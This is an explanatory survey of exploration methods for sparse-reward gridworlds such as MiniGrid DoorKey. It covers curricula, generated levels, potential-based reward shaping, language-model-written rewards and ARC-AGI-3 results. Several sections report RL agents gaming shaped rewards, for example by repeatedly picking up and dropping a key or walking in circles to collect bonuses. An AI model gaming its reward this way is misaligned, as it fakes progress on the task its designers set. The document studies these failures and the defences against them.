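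DoorKey seems well suited to this because the 5×5 and 16×16 grids require the same sequence of key, door and goal. Schraner trained a *teacher* agent to choose which of 18 MiniGrid tasks a PPO student should practise next. The student trained for 10,000 steps each time the teacher chose a task, and for 10 million steps in total. The table compares its average return with that of students trained on a single grid for all 10 million steps.

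| Grid | Training on that grid only | Teacher's curriculum | Best simple rule for choosing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 6×6 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| 8×8 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 16×16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Direct training was better on the three smaller grids, which isn't surprising, since a curriculum student would spend only about 560,000 steps on each task if the teacher divided them equally. On the largest grid, direct training never succeeded in testing, while the curriculum student reached the goal in at least 17 of 100 episodes. These are the best of three runs, so the advantage is encouraging but far from certain. The curriculum barely helped on KeyCorridor, where its students scored 0.05 or less on all six versions.

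The teacher's reward can also be sparse. If it were rewarded only when the student improved on the hardest task, it would receive nothing for most of training. Schraner therefore also tested a reward equal to the sum of the student's returns on all the tasks. This rewards the teacher earlier, but also gives it an incentive to choose easy tasks over the hardest one.

A badly chosen easy task can slow learning. *BabyAI* tested this with agents that copied demonstrations. Agents learning from scratch needed 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations to learn to reach a named object in a maze of rooms. Those that had first practiced reaching named objects in a single room needed only 183,000 to 216,000, but those that had practiced in a maze with just one object needed 444,000 to 602,000. Perhaps this last group had learned to walk to whatever object they saw, which fails when there are several.

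### Generating levels that need the key

A program can generate the practice tasks itself instead of choosing them from a fixed list. In *Adaptive Procedural Task Generation for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Fang, Savarese and colleagues (2020) train a generator to make tasks as similar as possible to the target task while keeping the agent's average return on them above a set minimum. A second network measures the similarity by estimating the probability that a recorded episode came from the target task.

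In one grid world, the generator began with the goal close to the agent and few obstacles. Between 15,000 and 30,000 steps, it moved the goal towards the far corner and built walls around it. At about 45,000 steps, it locked the room with a door and put the key further away. The agent could already walk to the goal by then, so it only had to learn the detour for the key.

Agents trained this way learned to collect keys and open rooms in the right order. Most of the alternatives failed on the harder targets, including DQN, three novelty bonuses (ICM, RND and RIDE), randomly generated tasks and two other curriculum methods. Both parts of the generator's objective mattered. In a test on a robot task, a generator that considered only similarity often made the tasks hard too quickly, while one that considered only the agent's return kept producing easy ones. However, the generator had an advantage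 because Fang and colleagues had given it keys, doors and walls to build with.

Random maze generation is poorly suited to teaching agents to unlock doors. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, published in January 2026, uses mazes with a key and a locked door in random positions. In most of them, an open path leads to the goal, so the agent can ignore the key, treat the door as a wall, and get very little practice at unlocking.

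A better curriculum would favour levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. The best possible return is usually unknown, so algorithms estimate the gap. One common estimate is how far the agent's return exceeded its prediction, and another is how far its best return so far exceeds its current prediction. Both tend to select levels that the agent already solves fairly often.

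The 2026 method, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks for disappointments instead. At each step of an episode, it makes several estimates of the return by adding the rewards from the next k steps to the value that the agent predicts for the state it has reached by then. The score for looking n steps ahead is

highest estimate for k = 0 to n − estimate for k = n

and the method averages this over different values of n and over the episode. A level scores highly if the agent reached a position that it rated as promising and then failed to make use of it. A level that the agent has never solved scores zero, because it may be impossible. The student therefore still has to get through a locked door by luck before the method can recognise such a level as useful practice.

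A companion method, DEGen, uses these scores to train a generator that creates each part of the maze only when that part comes into the student's view. The generator therefore receives rewards throughout the episode, whereas one that builds the whole maze in advance gets feedback on its design only at the end.

The tests used hand-designed mazes that the agent could solve only by unlocking the door, with eight runs per method. After training on 13×13 levels, DEGen's students did best. Among methods that save random levels and replay the useful ones, the new score did much better than the two older estimates. At 17×17 and 21×21, random generation is even less likely to produce a maze that needs the key. Success fell for every method trained on these larger levels, but DEGen's lead grew. All students received the same number of updates, but training with DEGen takes about four times as long,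 so the simpler replay methods may still be the better choice on small grids.

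## How do intermediate rewards and subgoals help, and how do they fail?

DoorKey gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal, so an obvious remedy, called *reward shaping*, is to also reward the agent for taking the key and opening the door. This can split one long search into several short ones, much as starting next to the goal does, and it needs no recorded run. But the designer has to choose what to reward, and the agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards instead of finishing the task.

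### Farming the key

In the 5×5 grid from earlier, the agent can reach the goal in eight actions. If it also gets a bonus of 0.2 every time it picks up the key, it can earn more by never reaching the goal. After one move the key is directly ahead, so the agent can alternate "pickup" and "drop" until time runs out. In 250 steps it picks up the key 125 times and earns 25 points. The direct route earns 0.2 for the key and 0.9712 for the goal, or about 1.17 points.

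With a discount of 0.99 per step, this *farming* is still worth about 9.1, compared with 1.1 for the direct route. The agent gains nothing by finishing at the last moment, because that takes six actions and earns 0.1, while three more pickups in the same time earn 0.6. The direct route would be the better choice only if the bonus were below about 0.02.

Agents also do this in practice. Metoyer trained 20 agents on DoorKey 8×8 with a fixed bonus that they could earn repeatedly from the same kind of event. All 20 repeated the event to collect the bonus, making about 297 pickups per episode out of the 320 the time limit allows.

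Giving each bonus only once per episode stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which policy is best. With a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 outweighs the discounting from a detour of about 20 steps, so an agent would make that detour to fetch a key even when an open path already leads to the goal. Subgoal bonuses can also hinder learning, as they did on most of the EscapeRoom layouts.

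### Shaping with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of extra reward that never changes the best policy, and proved it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

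A rise in potential therefore earns a payment, and a fall costs the agent. Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens for every state between the first and the last, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

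If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. According to *TACO* (2026), the best policy's Q-values in a state s all fall by Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change.

On the 5×5 grid, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.2 while the agent holds the key, 0.6 once the door is unlocked, and 0 when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the eight-step solution earns these extra rewards:

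| Action | Potential before and after | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pickup | 0 → 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.1960 |
| left | 0.2 → 0.2 | −0.002 | −0.0020 |
| toggle | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.394 | 0.3823 |
| forward | 0.6 → 0.6 | −0.006 | −0.0058 |
| forward | 0.6 → 0.6 | −0.006 | −0.0057 |
| right | 0.6 → 0.6 | −0.006 | −0.0056 |
| forward, onto the goal | 0.6 → 0 | −0.600 | −0.5592 |

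The last column sums to zero. Farming the reward by repeating "pickup" and "drop" also gains nothing. "Pickup" gives a reward of 0.198, and "drop" gives a reward of −0.2 one step later, which is worth 0.99 × −0.2 = −0.198 at the time of the pickup.

It is easy to overlook the need to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, a rule that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017). Without it, an agent that unlocked the door and then let the time run out would keep a shaping reward of 0.99^250 × 0.6, or about 0.05. With a time limit of 30 steps, it would keep 0.44. The potential can also change during training without breaking the guarantee, a result the same paper attributes to Devlin and Kudenko (2012).

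Shaping can speed up learning even though the total shaping reward is fixed, because the rewards arrive early. The agent gets 0.198 as soon as it takes the key, long before any value could propagate back from the goal. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potential. In the example, an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at 0.2 in every state with the key would compute a target of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 for its first pickup, which equals the shaping reward.

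Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess about which states are good. A bad guess does not change which policy is best, but the agent may take longer to find it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the task. Recent work often shapes rewards with a potential. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) shapes DoorKey 5×5 with a potential that rises along the chain of key, door and goal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses one so that its rewards for position do not add a second loophole to the one under study.

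Designers can even convert novelty bonuses into potential-based rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one method, which sets a state's potential to the novelty reward the agent can expect from that state onwards.

### DenseDoorKey, a practical design

Many designers skip the formula and pay for subgoals directly. In November 2026, *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* introduced DenseDoorKey, a version of DoorKey that pays 0.2 for taking the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. On each step, the agent also receives

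0.01 × (distance to the next subgoal before the step − distance after it)

where the distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. On the eight-step route, the agent earns 0.01 for its step towards the key, 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door, 0.01 for each of three steps towards the goal, and 1 for arriving, for a total of 1.64.

This design does not meet the condition. Its distance term is a difference in potential without a discount factor, so it cancels exactly only if γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent can step towards the key for +0.01, turn around in two actions, and step back for a loss of 0.01, which is only 0.0097 when discounted to the time of the first step. Pacing back and forth forever would be worth about 0.005, far too little to outweigh the goal reward.

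The bonuses for the key and the door matter more, because the agent keeps them. A potential-based version would subtract 0.2 whenever the agent dropped the key, and the rest at the end of the episode. The paper's mathematical model does not include a "drop" action. If the learning agents lack it too, each agent can pick up the key only once and always gains by going on to the goal. With MiniGrid's full set of actions and no limit on repeat bonuses, an agent could keep collecting the key bonus by dropping the key and picking it up again, just as it could on the 5×5 grid.

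Scores that include intermediate rewards are also harder to interpret than success rates. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8×8 grid, DQN averaged 0, while a variant that chooses actions less greedily averaged 0.74. The variant's average rose to 1.02 when an optimisation program added promising states and actions to its memory. An agent can earn about 0.6 by taking the key and opening the door without ever reaching the goal, so it is hard to tell from an average of 0.74 how often the agents reached it.

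### Rewards written by a language model

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the intermediate rewards as a short program. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function. The function can use the agent's position, what it is carrying, the step count and text descriptions of events. It can also keep notes during an episode, so it can pay a bonus just once.
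2. PPO trains with this function for 500 episodes.
3. An automatic check looks for signs of trouble, and the model revises the function in light of the results. Steps 2 and 3 run up to three times.
4. PPO trains with the final version for 3,000 episodes.

The table gives the success rate in the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. "First attempt" means the model wrote one function and never revised it.

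| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After refinement | Hand-written reward | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 13.2 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| KeyCorridorS3R1 | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |

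On DoorKey 8×8, refinement nearly matched the human-written reward, and on KeyCorridor it did much better. Average success on BlockedUnlockPickup stayed below 1% with every method. In FourRooms, which has no keys, every kind of extra reward made the result worse.

RND did poorly on the 5×5 grid because of its bonus size, which was 0.1 in the table. With 0.01, RND reached 100% on that grid, and with 0.5 it reached 4.5%. On the 8×8 grid, RND never got above 0.9% with any of the three sizes.

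The low figures without shaping also depend on the training setup. Without any bonus, Metoyer's PPO agents solved KeyCorridorS3R1 in every run and DoorKey 8×8 in about half. Those runs lasted 2 million steps, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on KeyCorridor for 3,000 episodes, or at most 810,000 steps. Good intermediate rewards probably matter less for a PPO agent with better settings or longer training.

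#### How the written rewards fail

One of the most damaging faults was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards on many steps outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every forward move on DoorKey 8×8. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving forward forever is worth up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, about twice the reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

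In other cases the model got details of the environment wrong, for instance by using the wrong number for an action or relying on information that the function did not receive. Less often, the rewards were too small to have any effect.

The automatic check warns of flooding if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. This rule can give a false warning, since an agent that has just learned to take the key may also meet both conditions. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule in a test with three runs, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%.

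#### What the refinement adds

PPO without shaping reached only 4.7% on DoorKey 8×8 when it trained for as many episodes as the refined version used in total, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. When the model rewrote the function with only the success rate and average reward as feedback, the final figures were 68.6% on DoorKey 8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common faults raised them to 87.6% and 70.7%, so much of the benefit came from general advice that the model could have had from the beginning.

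In the fairest comparison, the versions with and without refinement both received a complete description of the environment and the same list of faults from the beginning, and refinement started from the same function that the other version used. Wang and colleagues ran this with three language models and ten paired runs for each comparison.

| Language model | Task | First attempt | After refinement |
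|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. The test had little power, so this is only weak evidence that refinement is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, four runs improved and six stayed the same. With only four changes, all in the same direction, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which the correction multiplies by six to give 0.75. The results show more clearly that a well-informed first attempt leaves much less to repair.

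Success depends heavily on which function the model writes. Wang and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey 8×8 with every combination of five functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. Training with a single unchecked function is therefore risky, though a short trial run is enough to identify the worst ones.

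### Satisfied agents that never open the door

If farming is the danger, a cap on the total bonus looks like a natural safeguard. Metoyer tested this in November 2026 with agents that have three needs: to see new views, to take an object and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little on every step until the matching event relieves it. The reward on each step is the fall in

D = (need for views)² + (need to take)² + (need to open)²

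D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting value of D minus its final value, because the intermediate values cancel as they do with potential-based rewards. An agent can therefore collect at most 0.75 from them, with or without discounting.

Metoyer then gave the agents a shortcut by making the "done" action, which normally does nothing, reset all three needs to zero. With this shortcut, agents solved DoorKey 8×8 in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and KeyCorridorS3R1 in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20. The DoorKey agents took the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

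Agents could earn more under this reward by reaching the goal than by giving up on it. An episode that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75, but on each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, Metoyer found a solution worth at least 1.46 that used the shortcut once or twice and still reached the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7, and their actions remained close to random.

A likely reason is that the shortcut removed almost all of the reward for subgoals. At the slower of the two growth rates, each need rises by 1/160 per step. A random agent chooses "done" about once in seven steps, so its needs usually stay near 7/160, or 0.044. Taking the key then yields a reward of 0.044², or about 0.002, compared with 0.25 at the start of the episode, so the agent again has almost no reward signal for learning to take the key.

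In one DoorKey comparison, agents solved the task in 20 of 20 runs with the needs but no shortcut, in 11 of 20 with the task reward alone, and in 1 of 20 with the shortcut. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the shortcut raised the last result to only 3 of 20, while a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20 of 20.

Agents farmed even without the shortcut when their needs grew quickly. On DoorKey, no agent farmed the key at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At a still higher rate, agents that farmed lost points overall, because their other needs kept growing while they picked up and dropped the key. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked the key back up early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end.

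These agents were not following the best policy for their reward, so a proof about that policy would not have helped them. Ng and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, since PPO may not find the policy it preserves.

### Potentials from a language model's plan

A designer who wants the guarantee still has to choose a potential. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) derived one from a language model's plans. They described a DoorKey 5×5 grid in text, asked the model for a list of moves, and gave a higher potential to each state-action pair in the plan.

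Bhambri and colleagues tried four language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and none produced a working DoorKey plan unaided. They then added a verifier, a program that rejects impossible moves and prompts the model again. With the verifier, only GPT-3.5 reached the goal, in 15 actions on average. PPO and A2C learned much faster with shaping potentials derived from the complete plans, but plans that stopped short of the goal didn't help.

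Plans made of subgoals were less sensitive to flaws. In Household, a harder relative of DoorKey where the agent must choose the right key, the potential was the number of planned subgoals that the agent had achieved. This potential sped up Q-learning even when the plan contained only one of the five subgoals.

To use subgoals, the designer must supply a way to detect each one, such as checking whether the agent holds the key. The verifier for individual moves needs the grid's rules and current layout. A program with that information could usually find a shortest plan by breadth-first search, without the language model.

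*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) reduces the need for hand-written detectors. A language model proposes the subgoals for DoorKey, and an image model predicts from the picture which one the agent is working on.

### Blocking useless actions

A random agent in DoorKey spends much of its time on actions that can't help. *Action masking* removes these actions from the agent's choices. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* combines masks with intermediate rewards in a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of checks that a program works through from the top on every step.

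For each subgoal, the tree checks whether the agent has completed it and whether the agent is next to the relevant object. In LockedRoom, an agent far from the first door can only turn or go forward, and an agent next to it can only turn or toggle. The tree rewards the agent when a check becomes true and deducts points when it becomes false again, such as when the agent drops the key.

If a mask always leaves three actions, including the right one, the chance of randomly choosing every action in a given eight-step solution rises from one in 5.8 million to one in 6,561 (3⁸). Masks also directly prevent reward farming, because an agent that can only turn or walk can't drop the key.

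In LockedRoom, agents with masks succeeded in at least 80% of episodes on average over four runs. Agents with intermediate rewards but no masks reached at most 70%, and those with only the task reward almost never succeeded. Most of the gain therefore came from the rewards. The masks mattered more in a drone-delivery task with a key that could fall at random. After the researchers transferred the trained agents to a flight simulator, the success rate was 94% with masks and 45% with the same rewards alone.

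This method requires more task knowledge than the others in this section. The designer supplies the list of actions, the positions of the agent, keys, doors and goal, and the state of each door. GPT-5 writes the checks and masks, and a logic program tests the checks against a model of the grid's rules.

The test caught a mistake in LockedRoom. The first version of the check for an open door failed while the agent stood in the doorway and hid the door. A mask can also rule out a better solution that nobody anticipated, which may be why agents without masks sometimes did better on one of the robot-arm tasks.

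### Skills for subgoals that the agent finds itself

An agent can also look for its own subgoals. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, the agent turns moments of high novelty into *skills*, which are separate policies for bringing about a particular event. It works like this:

1. The agent explores with a novelty reward until it meets a state that is much more novel than usual.
2. It compares this state with duller ones from around the same time and works out which objects in the image made the difference. In MiniGrid, it swaps each object for its earlier version and measures how far the novelty falls.
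3. It defines a subgoal that counts as achieved whenever those objects look the same again, whatever the rest of the image contains.
4. It trains a skill to achieve the subgoal, with a reward that arrives only on success and ends the attempt.
5. In later episodes, it uses its skills to reach promising subgoals and explores from there.

The reward for reaching a subgoal trains only the skill for reaching it. It isn't counted when the agent chooses which skill to use, so the agent gains nothing on the main task by reaching the same subgoal repeatedly. The agent chooses a skill based on how much task reward the skill has brought in the past and how much is left to explore from its subgoal.

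The method had better final performance than three alternatives on KeyCorridorS5R3, a picture-based version of Taxi, and *Montezuma's Revenge*, with five runs each. The alternatives were an agent with only a novelty reward, an agent that explored with occasional random actions, and a version of the method whose subgoals required the entire image to match. The whole-image version beat the novelty-only agent in KeyCorridor but did worse in the other two tasks, so much of the method's success comes from ignoring irrelevant details. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a typical subgoal applied to about 71 different states, so the agent could use one skill in many places.

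This agent doesn't need to be told that keys or doors matter, but it does need a program that separates an image into objects. The simple program that works for MiniGrid relies on the background never changing. The agent also spends time on subgoals it can't control, such as the position of a moving enemy.

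## Does knowing what keys and doors do remove the problem?

A person who sees a key and a locked door usually fetches the key and tries it on the door, but an agent that starts with no knowledge has to discover that order by accident. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) took such knowledge away piece by piece to measure how much it helps people.

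### What disguised objects cost people

Dubey and colleagues built a browser game that resembles *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and an enemy, takes a key and carries it to a door. Only reaching the door with the key earns a reward, and a fatal mistake restarts the game. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

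Each version had 120 new players and the same layout, rules and shortest route. Only the appearance changed.

| Change to the original game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| plain coloured blocks instead of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| misleading pictures, such as spikes for the key | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
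| empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| the same, with a different look for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| no visual clues at all | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did when plain blocks replaced the objects. People therefore know to get the key first largely because they recognise the objects.

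Players took 2.4 times as long without that knowledge and 11 times as long without any visual clues. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth visiting and that similar things behave alike, matter more than facts about keys or ladders. The table only weakly supports this ranking. The version with decoys also hides what the objects mean, so its 7.7 minutes include the delay caused by the plain blocks. Hiding the meanings added 2.5 minutes and the decoys added another 3.4, which is not much more.

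The 20-minute figure for the hardest version may be an underestimate, because many players gave up. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. These players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves them left. In separate tests, turning the game on its side or reversing the controls raised the average time to about 3 minutes.

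To check whether the disguised games were simply harder to process visually, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning agent with a curiosity bonus on disguised versions of a smaller game. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its image-processing network treats similar patches of an image in similar ways. The step counts are averages over successful runs only.

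The smaller game also shows that knowing what the objects are explains only part of the human advantage. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million. When new textures hid what the objects were, people needed 6,500 and the agent still needed about 4 million. The human advantage therefore fell from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Most of it must come from something else, such as general expectations about objects, familiarity with games, or the ability to learn from a single failure.

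### A pre-trained model plays DoorKey

A pre-trained model could bring similar knowledge to DoorKey. Ma and colleagues tested this with Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that outsiders can only query. Jev takes a text description of a situation, a question and a fixed list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Unlike a language model, it doesn't generate text. Ma and colleagues did not train it on the grids.

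At each step, Jev was asked which of the seven MiniGrid actions to take, and the agent carried out the most probable one. The description Jev received listed what was ahead, to the left and to the right, what the agent was carrying, and how many tiles away each visible object was. Jev solved DoorKey 8×8 in all 50 test episodes, with or without hints about routes and distances. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 93%.

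However, the description also included instructions to collect the matching key, unlock the door and then enter the goal, so Jev didn't have to discover the order or even recall it. The experiment still shows that a pre-trained model can turn these instructions into moves without practice on the task, which is far more than an untrained DQN agent can do.

Earlier language models had more trouble with the moves. None of the four that Bhambri and colleagues tried in 2024 could plan a route through DoorKey 5×5 unaided. These models had to write the whole list of moves in advance, while Jev received a new description after every move and could correct its course.

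Jev's failures came in tasks without keys. Without the hints, its success rate fell from 96% to 40% in FourRooms and from 100% to 38% in MultiRoom-N4, a chain of rooms with unlocked doors. In both conditions, Jev received the same record of the tiles it had seen, so it failed because it had trouble turning the record into a route, not because it lacked memory.

Ma and colleagues also gave the descriptions to Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Jev did at least as well as Qwen on all nine MiniGrid tasks. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning and allowed it only a short answer naming an action.

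#### Using the model to train an agent

A pre-trained model could also supply Q-values instead of actions, but Ma and colleagues argue that Jev can only rank actions. Q-learning has to add a reward to a discounted value, so it needs numbers on a fixed scale. Jev can rate one action "high" and another "medium", but these labels don't specify how far apart the two values are.

Jev's choice of action is easier to use. In one method, DQN keeps its usual ε-greedy schedule but takes Jev's action whenever it would otherwise act randomly. DQN still learns only from the task reward, and it plays without Jev in the final test. In another method, the student copies Jev's choices.

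Methods of this kind improved results on several tasks after 10,000 steps, including some where plain DQN had never succeeded. Some students also did better than Jev. But 10,000 steps is a very short training run, since DQN needed 723,000 on the fixed 8×8 grid that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The results show that Jev's advice gives an agent a faster start, but not how much of the lead would remain after longer training.

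### Choosing the key without being able to reach it

Knowing that the key matters is much less useful to an agent that can't reach it. Ma and colleagues had Jev choose subgoals for a DQN student, such as taking the key or opening the door. The student earned 0.025 points for completing the chosen subgoal, up to 0.1 points per episode. After 20,000 steps on DoorKey 8×8, the student's success rate was zero. Students did no better when a hand-written rule or chance chose the subgoals, so Jev's choices were not the main obstacle. Each method was run only once, and the student didn't know which subgoal Jev had chosen. The success rate was also zero in variants that told the student the subgoal, though in those the hand-written rule chose it.

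Ma and colleagues analysed the problem more closely in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the student was a PPO agent with an RND bonus and Jev chose landmarks in the game as subgoals. Over three runs of 12 million decisions each, Jev chose the key 481,153 times (77% of its choices), but the student reached it only twice.

The student completed 0.36% of the subgoals that Jev chose and 1.98% of those chosen at random. The random choices included easier landmarks, so they produced more rewards to learn from. Jev's preference for the key was reasonable, since the player needs it. But Jev received no information about how often the student succeeded, so it had no basis for judging that a nearer target would have been more useful.

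This failure is therefore partly due to the question. A model given the student's success rates might choose better, but Ma and colleagues did not test this on the game.

### Puzzles that withhold their rules

DoorKey is a poor test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar task, because keys and doors appear in so many texts and games. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 avoid such familiar objects. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives only a 64×64 grid of colour codes and a list of legal actions. It gets no rules, list of objects, stated goal or intermediate reward.

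For people, this is closest to the plain-block version of Dubey and colleagues' game, where the objects have no obvious meaning but general expectations about objects still apply.

A model scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 if it completes every level in no more actions than the median for people who completed that level. The best frontier model scored 0.51% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and the best score was 7.78% in early July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

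In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, the top entry in ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also required the adapted setup. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

#### Memory between moves

The two setups differ in how much earlier information the model keeps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the early failure to the standard test program. After every move, the program deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest moves.

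OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with its reasoning retained and summaries in place of the deleted history. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that an average human tester would score about 48%.

GPT-6 Astra depended even more on memory. Its score rose from 62.7% on the standard setup to 98.6% on the adapted one at maximum effort, and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort. More reasoning on each move only partly made up for the loss of earlier reasoning, and it helped little when the model kept that reasoning.

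#### Experiments instead of exhaustive search

At maximum effort on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even after the systems could complete the games.

The model kept compact notes on rules, objects and unfinished plans. In one game, a note recorded the player's position, direction and empty inventory. An agent in DoorKey needs to track the same three things.

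Most smaller models still fail. In the results from October and November 2026, ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and a smaller DeepSeek model at 5.81%. The training data for all these models surely included text about keys and doors. The models probably differ in how well they can form a guess about an unknown rule, test it and use the result.

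A program around the model can supply part of that discipline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system tests a guess about a game with a short batch of actions, then writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files that remain when its working memory fills up. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. Frieder attributes this result to many design choices together, so it can't be credited to the files alone.

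ARC-AGI-3 is still well suited to this kind of experiment. The games are deterministic, so one clean test can show what an action does. Each game also has a definite goal, and the player can see how the grid changes, if at all, after every action.

### When the model never tries the needed step

Prior knowledge speeds up a search by making some actions more likely, which makes others less likely. Dubey and colleagues show that this can lower reward, using a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards at hidden places. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

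A random agent has a 1 in 5.8 million chance of playing the eight-step solution to DoorKey 5×5 without a mistake. A model that gives each correct action a probability of 0.9 has a chance of 0.9⁸, or 43%. But if the model gives one of the eight actions a probability of only one in a billion because the action looks pointless, its chance falls to about one in 2 billion, hundreds of times lower than the random agent's.

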